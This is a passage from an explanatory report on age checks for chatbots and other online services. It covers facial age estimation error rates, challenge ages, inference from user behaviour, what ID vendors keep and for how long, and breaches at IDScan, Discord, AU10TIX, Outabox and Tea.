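None of the four photograph sets consists of selfies taken to access an online service. NIST also does not test the effect of make-up, disguises or attempts to fool the camera. According to its slides on the programme, the test excludes liveness detection and the fallback checks, so a good score covers only the age estimate made between those steps.

NIST does not test what happens when a person tries again, either. Rijo describes an experiment in which NIST ran six algorithms on a man's daily self-portraits, taken over a decade. Even the steadiest algorithm's estimates varied from day to day with a standard deviation of more than two years. All six also overestimated his age by about five years on average. A minor who just misses the threshold may therefore pass on another attempt in different light, unless the operator limits attempts. An adult can also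 fail because of a bad photograph. Glasses increased the error in four of the six algorithms in NIST's first round.

Giving the software an earlier photograph of the same person, along with their age at the time, can reduce the error. In NIST's slides, the mean absolute error of an Idemia algorithm fell from 3.0 years to 2.0 with this method, and that of a Yoti algorithm fell from 3.0 to 2.6. But someone has to keep a photograph of the user's face linked to a verified age, so age estimation loses its main privacy advantage.

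### How a challenge age works

This hypothetical example assumes that errors in estimated age follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of three years. About two thirds of estimates would then be within three years of the person's real age. The mean absolute error would be about 2.4 years, close to that of the better algorithms in NIST's test.

With a pass mark of 18, a 16-year-old passes if the estimate is at least two years (two thirds of a standard deviation) too high, and about 25% would pass. With a challenge age of 25, the estimate has to be at least nine years (three standard deviations) too high, and only about 0.1% would pass.

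This improvement also means that the check refuses more adults. A 20-year-old passes only if the estimate is at least five years too high, so the check refuses about 95% of 20-year-olds. It also refuses about 5% of 30-year-olds, because their estimates are more than five years too low.

| Real age | Pass with a mark of 18 | Pass with a challenge age of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 75% | 5% |
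| 30 | almost 100% | 95% |

Real algorithms let through more minors than the bell curve predicts. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm passed 1.2% of 16-year-olds, about nine times the share in the illustration, although its mean absolute error for young adults was slightly smaller. One reason is that some 16-year-olds are almost 17. Another likely reason is that a single bell curve ignores groups whose ages an algorithm regularly overestimates. Operators should therefore rely on measured false acceptance rates, not rates calculated from an average error.

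### Why strict thresholds lead to more ID uploads

Hanaoka and colleagues also calculated how many adults a challenge age would inconvenience, giving equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. The table shows the results for Cognitec's algorithm on the immigration-office portraits. The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17, with less weight given to the youngest. The last column is a simple calculation of how many adults even a perfect estimator would refuse, since a challenge age of 25 excludes everyone aged 18 to 24.

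| Challenge age | Minors passed | Adults refused | Adults a perfect estimator would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 3.0% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 13.9% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 20.2% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% |

Nearly all the refusals come from the challenge age itself rather than the algorithm's errors. Better software makes it possible to lower the challenge age, but it can't reduce refusals much unless the operator does so. Cognitec's algorithm passed 3.0% of minors with a challenge age of 22, while Yoti's first entry needed a challenge age of 25 to reach about the same rate.

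A low refusal rate can be a bad sign. With a challenge age of 25, one algorithm in the test refused only 4.8% of adults, far fewer than a perfect estimator would, because it overestimated people's ages. It also passed 29% of minors.

Suppose a service has a million adult users, spread evenly between 18 and 71, and uses Cognitec's algorithm with a challenge age of 25. About 139,000 of them would have to take a second check. A chatbot with younger users would have to recheck a larger share. The second check is usually a document check, so a service that advertises face scans as an alternative to ID may still collect many licences and passports. The vendor's storage and deletion rules determine what happens to those documents.

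Most of the refused adults are under 25, and the youngest of them are among the people least likely to have a suitable document. Some can prove their age through a bank or mobile network instead, if the operator offers that. The others are excluded, which facial estimation was supposed to prevent.

An operator can reduce the number of uploads by accepting more risk. It could set a low challenge age for a mildly sensitive feature and a high one for sexual role-play, so that fewer adults need documents for ordinary use. It could also let adults who are refused keep a restricted version without further proof, as ChatGPT does.

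### Estimating the ages of younger teenagers

A challenge age of 25 works for a legal limit of 18 because the two are seven years apart. A gap that wide is much less useful for limits of 13 or 16. If a service set a challenge age of 23 for a limit of 16, it would refuse nearly all the 16-to-22-year-olds it could legally admit, and few 16-year-olds have a document to prove their age instead.

The software is also less accurate at these ages. In NIST's 2024 results, no algorithm placed more than 35% of 13-year-olds within a year of their real age, according to Lueks and colleagues. Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans* reported that the best algorithm for ages 13 to 16 in October 2024 had an average error of 1.88 years. It correctly placed 57% of that group in the 13-to-16 range, and wrongly placed 8.3% of 8-to-12-year-olds there.

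Those figures are two years old, and the newer algorithms are probably better. But Rijo reports that Ofcom still sees far fewer products that can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old than products that can tell a minor from an adult. This is a problem for laws that treat younger and older teenagers differently, and for chatbots that admit users from age 13.

### Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial

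Before its under-16 law took effect, the Australian government commissioned a broader test, the Age Assurance Technology Trial. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British company that tests such products, ran the trial and reported in 2025. The trial covered dozens of products, including document checks, facial estimation, inference and parental controls. It assessed their accuracy, privacy, security and ease of use, and tested some of them on school students.

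Australia's trial of age checks concluded that companies could check ages privately, efficiently and effectively, but that no single method suited every service. The results for facial estimation were more mixed. In June 2025 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that face scans had estimated students' ages to within 18 months in 85% of cases. The other 15% had larger errors, and even an 18-month error would often put a 15-year-old on the wrong side of a minimum age of 16.

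These figures are not directly comparable with NIST's. NIST runs algorithms on millions of stored official photographs, which gives precise rates for each age and group. The Australian trial had people use the products live, which is closer to how a chatbot would check ages but involves far fewer people. In both, facial estimation was least reliable near the age limit.

The trial's organisers also regard facial estimation as privacy-friendly, because users don't have to reveal who they are. Lueks and colleagues disagree. They argue that face images are highly sensitive, that the company doing the check would not normally have them already, and that users usually can't verify that it deletes them. This objection is much weaker if the image never leaves the user's phone.

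### Inferring age from conversations and habits

To infer ages, an operator trains software on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, or believes it knows, to find patterns that distinguish minors from adults. The software then estimates the probability that any other account belongs to a minor. Homework questions on weekday afternoons might raise that probability, for example, and questions about a mortgage might lower it.

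These signals are indirect, so a teacher preparing lessons with a chatbot could resemble a student, as could a parent checking a child's homework. Lueks and colleagues found no clear data on how well inference works and rate the certainty it provides as low. They cite the Australian trial as evidence that behaviour often can't distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. They see more promise in using inference to decide who needs a more precise check.

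Inferring age from a user's conversations has two advantages over a face scan. A user can ask an older brother to take the scan, but faking months of adult conversations is harder. Inference can also continue after signup, so it may detect when a child starts using an adult's account. Operators would have difficulty following Colorado's draft rules without something like it, because the rules require them to reassess a user's age when new signals appear.

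Inferring age from behaviour requires software to analyse what people do, which on a chatbot can include what they write. The operator already has the conversations, but users may not expect it to use them to estimate age. The Australian trial considered a broader form of inference, which combines a platform's own data with outside sources such as electoral enrolment, school year and the history of an email address.

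People seem to dislike having their age inferred from their online activity more than they dislike showing ID, even though inference requires the least from them. In a 2024 Australian survey that Lueks and colleagues cite, two thirds of adults were comfortable with proving their age online with an official ID, 38% with a face scan or voice print, and only about 16% with technology that tracks their online activity to work out their age. The survey covered online activity in general, and people might feel differently about a chatbot that already stores their messages.

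### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT in January 2026. Its announcement listed account data and usage patterns as signals, and the current help page adds the general topics users talk about. OpenAI does not explain how it identifies those topics, how it weights each signal, or which accounts it used for training.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved accounts that the software identifies as under 18 to a version called ChatGPT for Teens. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT for Teens* that this version avoids romantic language and does not imply that the chatbot has feelings. OpenAI says it shows no ads in accounts it predicts to be under 18. It therefore loses some revenue each time it mistakes an adult for a teenager, which gives it a reason to avoid that error.

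When OpenAI is not confident about a user's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer version. Like a challenge age, this catches more minors but also restricts more adults.

Adults who want the full version back can appeal through Persona. The January announcement mentioned only a selfie, but Persona may also ask for a government ID, and in Italy it may ask for both. Correcting an age estimate may therefore require a document, even though making the estimate did not. Not every account can use verification, although OpenAI says it is available to any adult moved to the teenage version by an updated prediction.

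OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it. This removes the main advantage of age prediction, because the system would no longer detect a younger sibling taking over the account.

OpenAI has not published error rates for the system. The best available figure comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report on the company's plans for an "adult mode" with erotic content. The newspaper found that the software classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. The Decoder compares this rate with roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, which would mean about 12 million minors could access the adult version. OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely.

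The 12% figure dates from early 2026 at the latest, and OpenAI has said it is still improving the system. The figure is also hard to compare with NIST's results. The best facial algorithms pass fewer than 3% of 17-year-olds when the challenge age is 25, but they do this by refusing nearly every adult under 25. ChatGPT's software has to classify everyone without a photograph and without sending a whole age group to Persona.

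There is no corresponding figure for adults, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how many of them ChatGPT wrongly restricts. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who ended up in the teenage version and objected to giving a selfie or ID to get out of it, but complaints don't show how common the error is.

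## What happens to an ID or face scan after it is submitted?

An adult who submits a selfie or an ID usually gets a result within minutes, but the images can be kept much longer. Vendors' published terms range from deleting them immediately to keeping them for three years, and the operator often chooses how long.

### A document check, step by step

The user photographs a driver's licence, usually on both sides, or the photo page of a passport. According to Liu and Scheffler, software first checks the image for blur, irregular fonts and traces of digital editing, then compares the layout with that of a genuine document from the same place.

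Next, the software reads the document. It converts the printed text into data and, on a US licence, decodes a barcode that repeats details such as the name, birth date, address and licence number. The text and barcode often don't match in forgeries. Passports also have a chip that a phone can read. The vendor Entrust also compares documents with identities that have leaked or otherwise become public, according to its *Identity Verification Services Product Privacy Notice*.

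Forgeries are harder to spot in a photograph than on a physical card. Holograms and microprinting may not show up well, and many states don't put a digital signature in the barcode, so the vendor has no cryptographic proof that the state issued the data. Federal law also restricts states from disclosing licence photos for comparison. Vendors often have staff review doubtful cases. Rescorla and colleagues found little independent data on how well remote forgery tests work. They note that the US Department of Homeland Security recommends a standard under which one fake in ten could pass, which suggests that it is hard to do much better.

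The user then takes a selfie or short video, and the software checks that a live person is present and compares the face with the portrait on the document. If they match, the software calculates the user's age from the birth date and sends the operator a result. According to Yoti's *Data Privacy*, the company's clients receive either an "over" or "under" result or an age in years.

| Step | Data it can create |
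|---|---|
| Photograph | Images of the document, a cropped portrait, device details, IP address |
| Reading | Name, birth date, address and document number as text; contents of the barcode or chip |
| Forgery tests | Authenticity scores, warnings, a reviewer's decision |
| Selfie | Photographs or video, result of the liveness test |
| Face comparison | Two face templates and a similarity score |
| Result | Pass or fail, age or birth date, a log entry |

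A check that only estimates age from a selfie creates far less data, but the service may still ask for an ID afterward. Character.AI does so only if the selfie check fails, according to PiunikaWeb's *Character AI age verification rollout currently restricted to US* (2025).

### What a face template is

A face template is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a neural network calculates from a photograph. Developers train the network so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. To compare templates *a* and *b*, software often uses their cosine similarity:

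similarity = (a₁b₁ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

The length of a template is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. If templates had only two numbers, a licence portrait of (0.6, 0.8) and a selfie of (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1. A stranger's template of (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0 with the portrait. The vendor sets a threshold between these values and accepts any similarity above it as a match.

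An attacker can train a neural network to turn face templates back into faces. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on attacks against face recognition, warns that many companies treat templates as safe to store or share, often unencrypted. *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who has one leaked template and can use the recognition system, but doesn't know how it works inside. The attacker runs public photographs through the system, trains a model on the resulting pairs of templates and faces, and then reconstructs the victim's face. *LBFTI* (2026) also aims for reconstructions that fool recognition systems the attacker did not use in training. If this works, a template stolen from one vendor could help someone impersonate the user at another.

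After a password leak, a company can make the old passwords useless by requiring everyone to choose new ones. A vendor can replace its templates too, by switching to a different network, but the user's face stays the same, so an attacker who has reconstructed it can run the picture through the new network. Companies usually protect passwords by storing only a scrambled value called a hash, which works because the user types exactly the same password each time. Vendors can't protect templates this way because two photographs of a face give slightly different templates.

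Many people's faces are already public on social media, so a thief may learn nothing new about someone's appearance from a stolen template. The vendor's records are more dangerous because they can connect the face to a legal name, a licence and the service the person wanted to use. A liveness test may stop someone who holds a picture reconstructed from the template up to a camera, though Rescorla and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes replace the camera feed.

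### Why companies keep the data

Once the vendor has a result, it no longer needs the images to establish the user's age, but there are other reasons to keep them, such as handling appeals. If the vendor has deleted them, a user who disputes a decision has to upload the document again, which is a minor nuisance.

Fraud detection is a better reason to keep data. A vendor can notice the same face appearing with ten different licences only if it has kept something from the earlier checks. To stop minors from retrying a face scan until they pass, a company also has to keep records of people who failed. Rescorla and colleagues point out that those people are more likely to be children.

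Companies also keep records for auditors and regulators. A Tennessee age-verification law requires companies to keep seven years of "anonymized age-verification data", a term that Liu and Scheffler consider unclear. Such records need not include images. The UK government's One Login service keeps audit logs for seven years, but its contractor deletes the face photo and biometric data after 30 days, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*.

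Real IDs and selfies would also be useful for training software to recognise forgeries. Persona says it does not use personal data to train any AI model, and Anthropic says it does not train its models on verification data. However, when Anthropic introduced its identity checks, Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* reported that Persona could use the data to improve its fraud prevention. If Persona doesn't train models on the data, it presumably uses it for things like adjusting rules or studying new kinds of fake, but users can't tell how Persona distinguishes this from training.

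### Storage by default

In November 2026, the security journalist Brian Krebs said on social media that over two dozen ID-checking companies were keeping the documents they scanned, in many cases because that was the default setting. Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* that the businesses using these companies often have to pay extra to stop them from keeping the documents.

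*Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (Krebs, 2026), published on 2 December, describes a study of 26 vendors by The Industry Group, which tracks companies that sell ID-scanning products. Ten of the vendors published nothing about how long they keep ID images. Vendors across the group offered ways to avoid storage, but they typically buried these options in documentation or reserved them for more expensive plans.

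If these are the same companies, the study is weaker evidence than the social media post suggests, because a vendor that publishes no policy may or may not keep scans. The study also looked at products for kiosks, shop counters and check-in desks, so its findings may not apply to the typical online check. The group did, however, review Persona's privacy policy.

In 2026, thieves offered IDScan's licence scans for sale. By default, new IDScan accounts collect everything and keep it indefinitely, according to the company's help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?* Clients can choose automatic deletion after a period between eight hours and one year. Krebs reported that clients on the cheapest plan could not change the retention setting, but the help page now lists automatic deletion for every plan. The cheapest plan still has no option to collect only anonymous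 data, so a bar on that plan that wants to count its visitors by age must also collect their identities.

According to the same page, IDScan makes an exception for US military IDs. Because federal law restricts copying them, it deletes those images automatically unless the client turns the setting off. This shows that deletion by default is technically possible and that the law can give a vendor a reason to do it.

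Plaid, which also checks identities, stores the data for as long as the business remains its client, unless the business arranges a different policy with Plaid's staff. Craig Keefner, an analyst at The Industry Group, told Krebs that the industry archives scans as records when it only needs a yes or a no. The group expects vendors to start advertising that they keep nothing, and to charge for storage instead. That would help, because businesses now save money by accepting the default, while the people in the photographs bear most of the risk.

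### What vendors promise chatbot users

OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI use Persona. Anthropic also uses Yoti for age checks, according to SQ Magazine. Persona and Yoti both publish stricter terms for age checks than for identity checks, even when the user submits the same licence and selfie for both. The table compares them with Entrust, whose face scan policy does not distinguish between age checks and identity checks.

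| Vendor and service | Published retention terms |
|---|---|
| Persona, age check | Deletes everything once it has a result, unless the operator asks it to keep some data longer |
| Persona, identity check | Follows the operator's instructions; destroys face scan data within three years of the user's last interaction, unless the law requires longer |
| Yoti, age check | Deletes personal information once it has shared the result |
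| Yoti, identity check | Up to 28 days, or longer for legal, regulatory or anti-fraud reasons |
| Entrust, face scans | Biometric data up to 365 days, photos and videos up to three years, unless the law requires longer |

OpenAI says Persona deletes IDs and selfies within seven days, which is longer than Persona's default. Seven days may be an outer limit, or OpenAI may have asked for more time. Anthropic sets the retention period for its own identity checks, but ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* noted that Anthropic's help page doesn't say how long that period is.

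Under its terms, Entrust deletes the face template up to two years before the photographs, even though anyone with the photographs could make a new template. US biometric laws may explain this. Krebs notes that Texas's one-year deadline for destroying biometric identifiers covers face geometry but not a photograph of a licence. Intellicheck says in its *Biometric Information Policy* that it saves neither the face scan nor the matching score, which shows that a vendor can compare faces without keeping a template.

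Even a short retention period can have exceptions. Where the law allows, the vendor Veriff may keep personal data for its own purposes, whatever schedule the client chose. If a client shortens the period, the change applies by default only to new checks, not to existing scans. Some vendors also pass the data to the client to store before deleting their own copy, according to an analyst report published by Ping Identity.

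### How much a thief could take

The number of scans in a vendor's store depends on how many checks it makes and how long it keeps each one:

scans in store = checks per month × retention in months

Suppose a vendor makes one million checks a month, each of a different person. If it deletes every scan after seven days, it holds about 230,000 at any time. If it keeps them for a year, it holds 12 million. The table shows what an intruder could copy.

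| What the intruder copies | Seven-day retention | One-year retention |
|---|---|---|
| The store, once | 230,000 | 12 million |
| The store, then every new scan for 30 days | 1.2 million | 13 million |
| Every new scan for a year, but not the existing store | 12 million | 12 million |
| The store, then every new scan for a year | 12.2 million | 24 million |

The shorter retention period reduces the loss from a quick theft about fiftyfold, as in the GUARD Act example, but only halves the loss if an intruder takes everything for a year. A vendor that deletes quickly but is slow to notice intruders can therefore still lose millions of scans. This is a realistic danger, since IDScan says an intruder had access to its systems for about five months.

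Shortening the retention period further leaves almost nothing to steal at any one moment. A vendor that deleted each scan after a minute would hold about 23 at a time, but an intruder who stayed for a year could still copy all 12 million scans as they arrived.

### What deletion, encryption and on-device processing protect against

Deleting an ID or face scan protects people from future break-ins, court orders and changes of company policy, but only if backups and subcontractors' copies are deleted too. Vendors can do this by encrypting the data and then destroying the key, which makes every copy unreadable at once. Authenticate includes this method in its *Biometric Information Retention and Destruction Policy* and promises to destroy backups too.

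Encryption protects data from someone who intercepts it on the way to the vendor, or who steals a disk or backup without the key. It offers much less protection against an intruder who controls the vendor's systems. Rescorla and colleagues explain that the vendor needs the keys to use the data, so a dishonest or compromised vendor can decrypt it.

Hashing has a similar weakness. IDScan has an option, off by default, to store a hash in place of each ID number. But a California licence number is one letter and seven digits, so there are only 260 million possibilities. A thief could hash them all within minutes and look for matches, unless the hash also depended on a secret key. It is safer to replace the whole scan with a short record such as "over 18, checked on 3 December". In *IDScan confirms breach after 170M identity documents put up for sale*, McConvey (2026) predicts that the breach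 will renew debate over whether such records and encrypted vaults should replace stored images.

If the check runs on the user's device, as Discord says its face estimation does, the vendor has no central store of scans, and a thief would have to attack phones one at a time. But the check is also weaker. Liu and Scheffler point out that a phone may be unable to consult the issuer's records, may run less thorough forgery tests and is easier for its owner to tamper with. These weaknesses might help a determined teenager pass as an adult.

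### Can an outsider verify a promise to delete?

An outsider cannot search every server and backup for a leftover copy, so a promise to delete data is very hard to confirm. When Discord dropped Persona after users objected to checks that did not run on their devices, Persona said it had deleted the data immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Vague Age Verification Laws Fuel Surge in ID Tech Vendors*.

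Passing an independent audit makes careless storage less likely but doesn't prove that a vendor has deleted a particular passport image. Biometric Update's *Green lights for Intellicheck, BeyondID affirm secure standards for data safety* describes audits that examine a company's security systems, policies and procedures. An auditor could test deletion more directly by submitting marked test documents without warning, waiting until the deletion deadline and then searching the vendor's live systems, backups and subcontractors for them. The auditor would need wide access, and the vendor would have to publish the results for users to benefit.

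Users can ask what data a company holds, but Persona refers these requests to the operator, and the answer is still only what the companies themselves report. The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate Persona and take action against it. But Persona's terms require US residents to bring disputes over face scans individually rather than as a class action, and few people would sue on their own over a single undeleted selfie.

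Researchers can measure what leaves a user's device. Kotaku's *New report suggests age verification service used by PlayStation and Meta* describes a study of Yoti's service. The study found that the service collected detailed browser and device data beyond what an age check needs, and relied on sharing sensitive information with other companies, including the payment company Stripe. Yoti called it "wholly false" that its platform sends face images to third parties, but that denial does not cover device data.

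This kind of measurement cannot show what a vendor does with an image once it reaches the server. It works much better for on-device checks, because a researcher who controls the phone can record its traffic and see whether the image leaves the device.

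## Which stores of identity data have been breached?

Outsiders often learn what identity data a company has kept only after someone steals it. Five incidents between 2024 and 2026 exposed licences, passports or face photographs, or a login that could have given access to them. Only one, at the chat platform Discord, clearly involved data from online age checks. The largest, at IDScan, mostly involved cards that people had handed over in person.

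### IDScan: licences scanned at the counter

IDScan, a Louisiana company, sells ID-checking technology to businesses such as car rental firms, cannabis dispensaries, gun stores and banks. Typically someone scans a customer's card at the door, and IDScan stores the scan in its cloud and uses it to verify later scans (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*). Some of these scans are age checks, and some are compulsory. Illinois requires dispensaries to scan every customer's ID electronically but doesn't limit how long anyone may keep the image, Krebs notes.

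On 31 August 2026, a source alerted Brian Krebs to Nexus, a new service that sold scans of identity documents and advertised on a Russian cybercrime forum. Its free sample was Krebs's own Virginia licence. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the next day that the sellers claimed to have more than 153 million driver's licences from the United States and Canada, over 10 million ID cards, more than three million travel documents and at least 579,000 medical cards. An empty search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results each, or some 172 million records. This fits the sellers' total, but it is not an independent count because they also ran the search engine.

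The sellers said only that the scans came from "a major identity verification company". Krebs identified the company mainly from the timestamps on the images. The scans of his own licence were from a day in June 2025 when he had flown to the Midwest. With permission, he looked for the licences of more than a dozen friends and relatives and found nine. All nine people had been travelling on or very near the dates shown. Krebs had shown a passport, not his licence, at airport security, which had at first looked like the source. His mother's images were only seconds apart from his, and they had handed their licences to a Hertz rental agent at the same time.

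Zach Edwards, a privacy researcher, had not rented a car. His timestamp fell during a trip to Las Vegas in August 2026, and the only place he was sure had scanned his licence was a Planet13 dispensary. IDScan listed Hertz as a client and had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet13. Its machines also scan cards in infrared and ultraviolet light, and Krebs's record on Nexus contained both kinds of image. This evidence was circumstantial, but IDScan confirmed a breach on 4 September, three days after the FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation.

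### How long did the intruders have, and how many people did they reach?

IDScan's *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026) dates the intrusion from 4 April to 2 September 2026. IDScan's filing with the Illinois attorney general gives the start date as 1 April. The sellers claimed they had been copying new data continuously for more than a year.

It is unclear from the timestamps when the breach began. Krebs's scan is ten months older than the start date IDScan gives, but the company keeps scans indefinitely by default, so someone who broke in during April 2026 could have taken it from the archive. The intruders were evidently still collecting new scans in late summer, since Edwards's licence had been in the system for only weeks and the number of licences on Nexus rose by nearly 400,000 in a day. IDScan's technology performs about 700,000 checks a day, so live copying could easily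 account for that increase.

The two sides are even further apart on the number of victims. IDScan told Illinois that preliminary estimates put it at 13 to 15 million people, and *IDScan Breach Filing* (Gonzales, 2026) describes a filing that lists 13 million. Part of the gap arises because the sellers counted records, and some people appear more than once, as Botcrawl's *IDScan Data Breach May Expose 153 Million Driver's Licenses* points out. But if the sellers' count and IDScan's estimate were both right, the average victim would have ten to twelve licence records on Nexus, which is plausible for a regular dispensary customer but not for someone who rents a car twice a year.

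The true number of people may therefore be well above IDScan's estimate. The company said it had not seen the whole stolen collection, because full access required payment, and Whittaker notes that it did not explain how it reached its figure. IDScan has not said how the intruders got in, but it told Illinois that it had restricted or shut down some of its APIs (the interfaces through which clients' software requests data), which suggests the intruders may have used one.

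IDScan is offering free credit monitoring and says it knows of no misuse of the data. At first, few people could have found its notice because the web page was coded so that search engines would not list it, according to Smalley (2026), in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. By then the company faced several lawsuits, four according to eSecurity Planet's *IDScan Faces Four Lawsuits Over Alleged Driver’s License Breach*. Nexus disappeared shortly after Krebs published his story, but the sellers have not claimed to have deleted anything, according to Risky Business.

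Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the case. Masnick (2026), a longstanding critic of age checks, concluded in *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* that "There is no safe age verification", and made the same point about earlier breaches. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web in breach*, argued that the breach exposed the limits of scanning physical cards and strengthened the case for digital credentials that reveal less. IDScan says the breach affected only VeriScan, the product behind these stored scans. The breach is therefore much better evidence about vendors that archive licences, whether they check customers in person or remotely, than about face scans that never leave a phone.

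### Discord: the documents of people who appealed

Discord's case is closer to what a chatbot user might experience. In September 2025, intruders got into the system Discord used for customer support. Discord told users about the breach on 3 October and mentioned a "small number" of ID images. About a week later, it said that ID photographs of around 70,000 users might have leaked. It had collected the photographs to review appeals about age.

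The intruders, who wanted a ransom, claimed to have taken far more. Cyber Daily's *Discord updates breach disclosure, government IDs of tens of thousands compromised* (2025) reports that the malware researcher vx-underground put the number of stolen photographs related to age verification at 2,185,151. Discord called the circulating numbers incorrect and part of the extortion attempt. The intruders admitted that they did not know how many IDs they had, but they believed it was more than 70,000 because they had found about 521,000 support tickets about age verification.

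If the photograph and ticket counts are both accurate, each ticket had about four photographs on average. These could include both sides of a card, selfies and repeated attempts, so two million photographs would not mean two million people. One user can also open several tickets, so the 521,000 tickets are not a count of people either. Discord's figure could still be too low, but the intruders had an obvious reason to exaggerate their own. Regulators may know more than the public does. ICO's *IC-472883-W2L4* (2026) records that the UK's data protection regulator withheld information from someone who asked for further details of a breach Discord had reported.

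It is also unclear who made the mistake. The intruders said they had used a support agent's account at an outsourced provider and had access for 58 hours, according to TechRadar's *Discord reveals more on data breach*. SecurityWeek's *Customer Service Firm 5CA Denies Responsibility for Discord Data Breach* reports that Discord blamed its contractor 5CA, which denied that it had been hacked or had handled government IDs for Discord. 5CA said the incident happened outside its systems, but that "human error" might have played a part. Zendesk, whose support software the intruders reportedly targeted, said no vulnerability in its products caused the breach.

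Most of these claims can be true at once. Someone who obtains a support agent's password can log in to a client's ticketing system without breaking into the systems of the agent's employer or the software company. But Discord and 5CA can't both be right about whether 5CA handled the IDs.

Discord had hired another company, k-ID, to run the age checks. Tony Allen, whose Age Check Certification Scheme had certified k-ID, investigated and said that k-ID never stores ID documents and was not involved. His scheme has an interest in defending a company it certified, but Discord also traced the leak to customer support. The likely explanation, according to *Discord Security Incident* (Allen, 2025), is that people who failed the check complained and a support contractor handled their complaints without referring them back to k-ID.

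This makes appeals a weak point even in a well-designed system. If a service asks adults who have been refused access to attach a licence to a support ticket, the vendor's promise to delete documents does not cover that copy. An operator could reduce the risk by sending people back to the vendor for a second check, or by giving support staff a tool that shows a document once without saving it.

Discord cut off the contractor's access and notified the authorities. A user, Jacqueline Uceta, has filed a proposed class action, according to Top Class Actions (2025). Discord has since extended its age checks, but it expects to classify most adults by age inference and ask only the rest for a face scan or an ID, according to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*. If that works, fewer adults will have to submit documents that could be exposed in a breach.

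### AU10TIX, Outabox and Tea

AU10TIX is an Israeli vendor that has checked identities for TikTok, Uber and X. In June 2024, 404 Media reported that some of the company's administrative login details had been available online for more than a year. Anyone who found them could have accessed photographs of users' faces and driver's licences. AU10TIX said it saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the data, so the exposure is confirmed but theft is not. EFF, a digital rights group, cited the incident as proof that such leaks are only a matter of time. AU10TIX also sells age estimation, but the clients in 404 Media's report used it for broader identity verification.

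Outabox supplied sign-in kiosks to clubs in Australia, mostly in New South Wales, where registered clubs must sign in guests. The kiosks could scan visitors' driver's licences and photograph their faces, which also helped clubs recognise gamblers who had asked to be kept out. In May 2024 a website appeared that let people search for their names among what its creators said were more than a million records. The creators claimed that Outabox had given the data to overseas software developers and then failed to pay them. Outabox acknowledged a possible breach of a sign-in system, and police arrested a man in Sydney within days. If the creators' account is right, the people who leaked the data had received it for their work and didn't need to break in.

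Tea is an American app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. To check that new users were women, it asked them for a selfie and, in its earlier days, an ID. In July 2025, users of the message board 4chan found that an old Tea storage system required no password. Tea confirmed that the system exposed about 72,000 images. About 13,000 were selfies and IDs submitted to verify accounts, and the rest came from posts, comments and messages. A second exposure revealed more than a million private messages, some about abortions and infidelity.

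Tea had told users it would delete their verification selfies, but later said it had kept the old data to meet law enforcement requirements about cyberbullying. People shared the women's photographs online, and somebody made a map that claimed to show where they lived. The women had given their documents to a service that promised to make them safer, and a chatbot operator would ask its users to do much the same.

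### Have chatbot operators lost identity documents?

The known incidents involving chatbots have mostly exposed other kinds of data. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had taken names, email addresses and approximate locations from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The data was about people with accounts on its developer platform, and OpenAI said no chats or government IDs were included. In October 2025, the security publication Cybernews reported that two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left more than 43 million messages on an unprotected server.

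Fortune (2026) covered an incident at Persona, the vendor that OpenAI and Anthropic use, but it involved exposed code. None of these cases shows that documents from chatbot age checks are safe. Large-scale age checks on chatbots are very new, so there has been little time for anyone to steal the documents or for a theft to become known.

A breach could be worse for chatbot users than for car rental customers if it connected their identity documents with their conversations. A thief with both a user's licence and their messages to a companion chatbot could blackmail them. Keeping the documents with a vendor and the conversations with the chatbot operator makes this harder, because an intruder has to break into both.

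### What the five incidents have in common

In the table, an outside company means one working for the business that the person was dealing with.

| Incident | Why the data existed | Online age check? | Other identity check? | Outside company involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDScan, 2026 | Checks at rental desks, dispensaries and other premises | No; some were age checks in person | Yes | Yes, the ID-checking vendor |
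| Discord, 2025 | Appeals about age | Yes | No | Yes, customer support, though 5CA disputes its role |
| AU10TIX, 2024 | Identity checks for online platforms | Possibly some | Yes | Yes, the ID-checking vendor |
| Outabox, 2024 | Signing in visitors to clubs | No | Yes | Yes, the kiosk supplier and allegedly its developers |
| Tea, 2025 | Checking that users were women | No | Yes | No; Tea's own old storage |

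Four of the five incidents involved an outside company. This doesn't show that outside companies are less careful. Operators often hire them because they are better at checking documents, and a vendor with many clients is a bigger target. But the operators' customers usually did not choose these companies and may never have heard of them.

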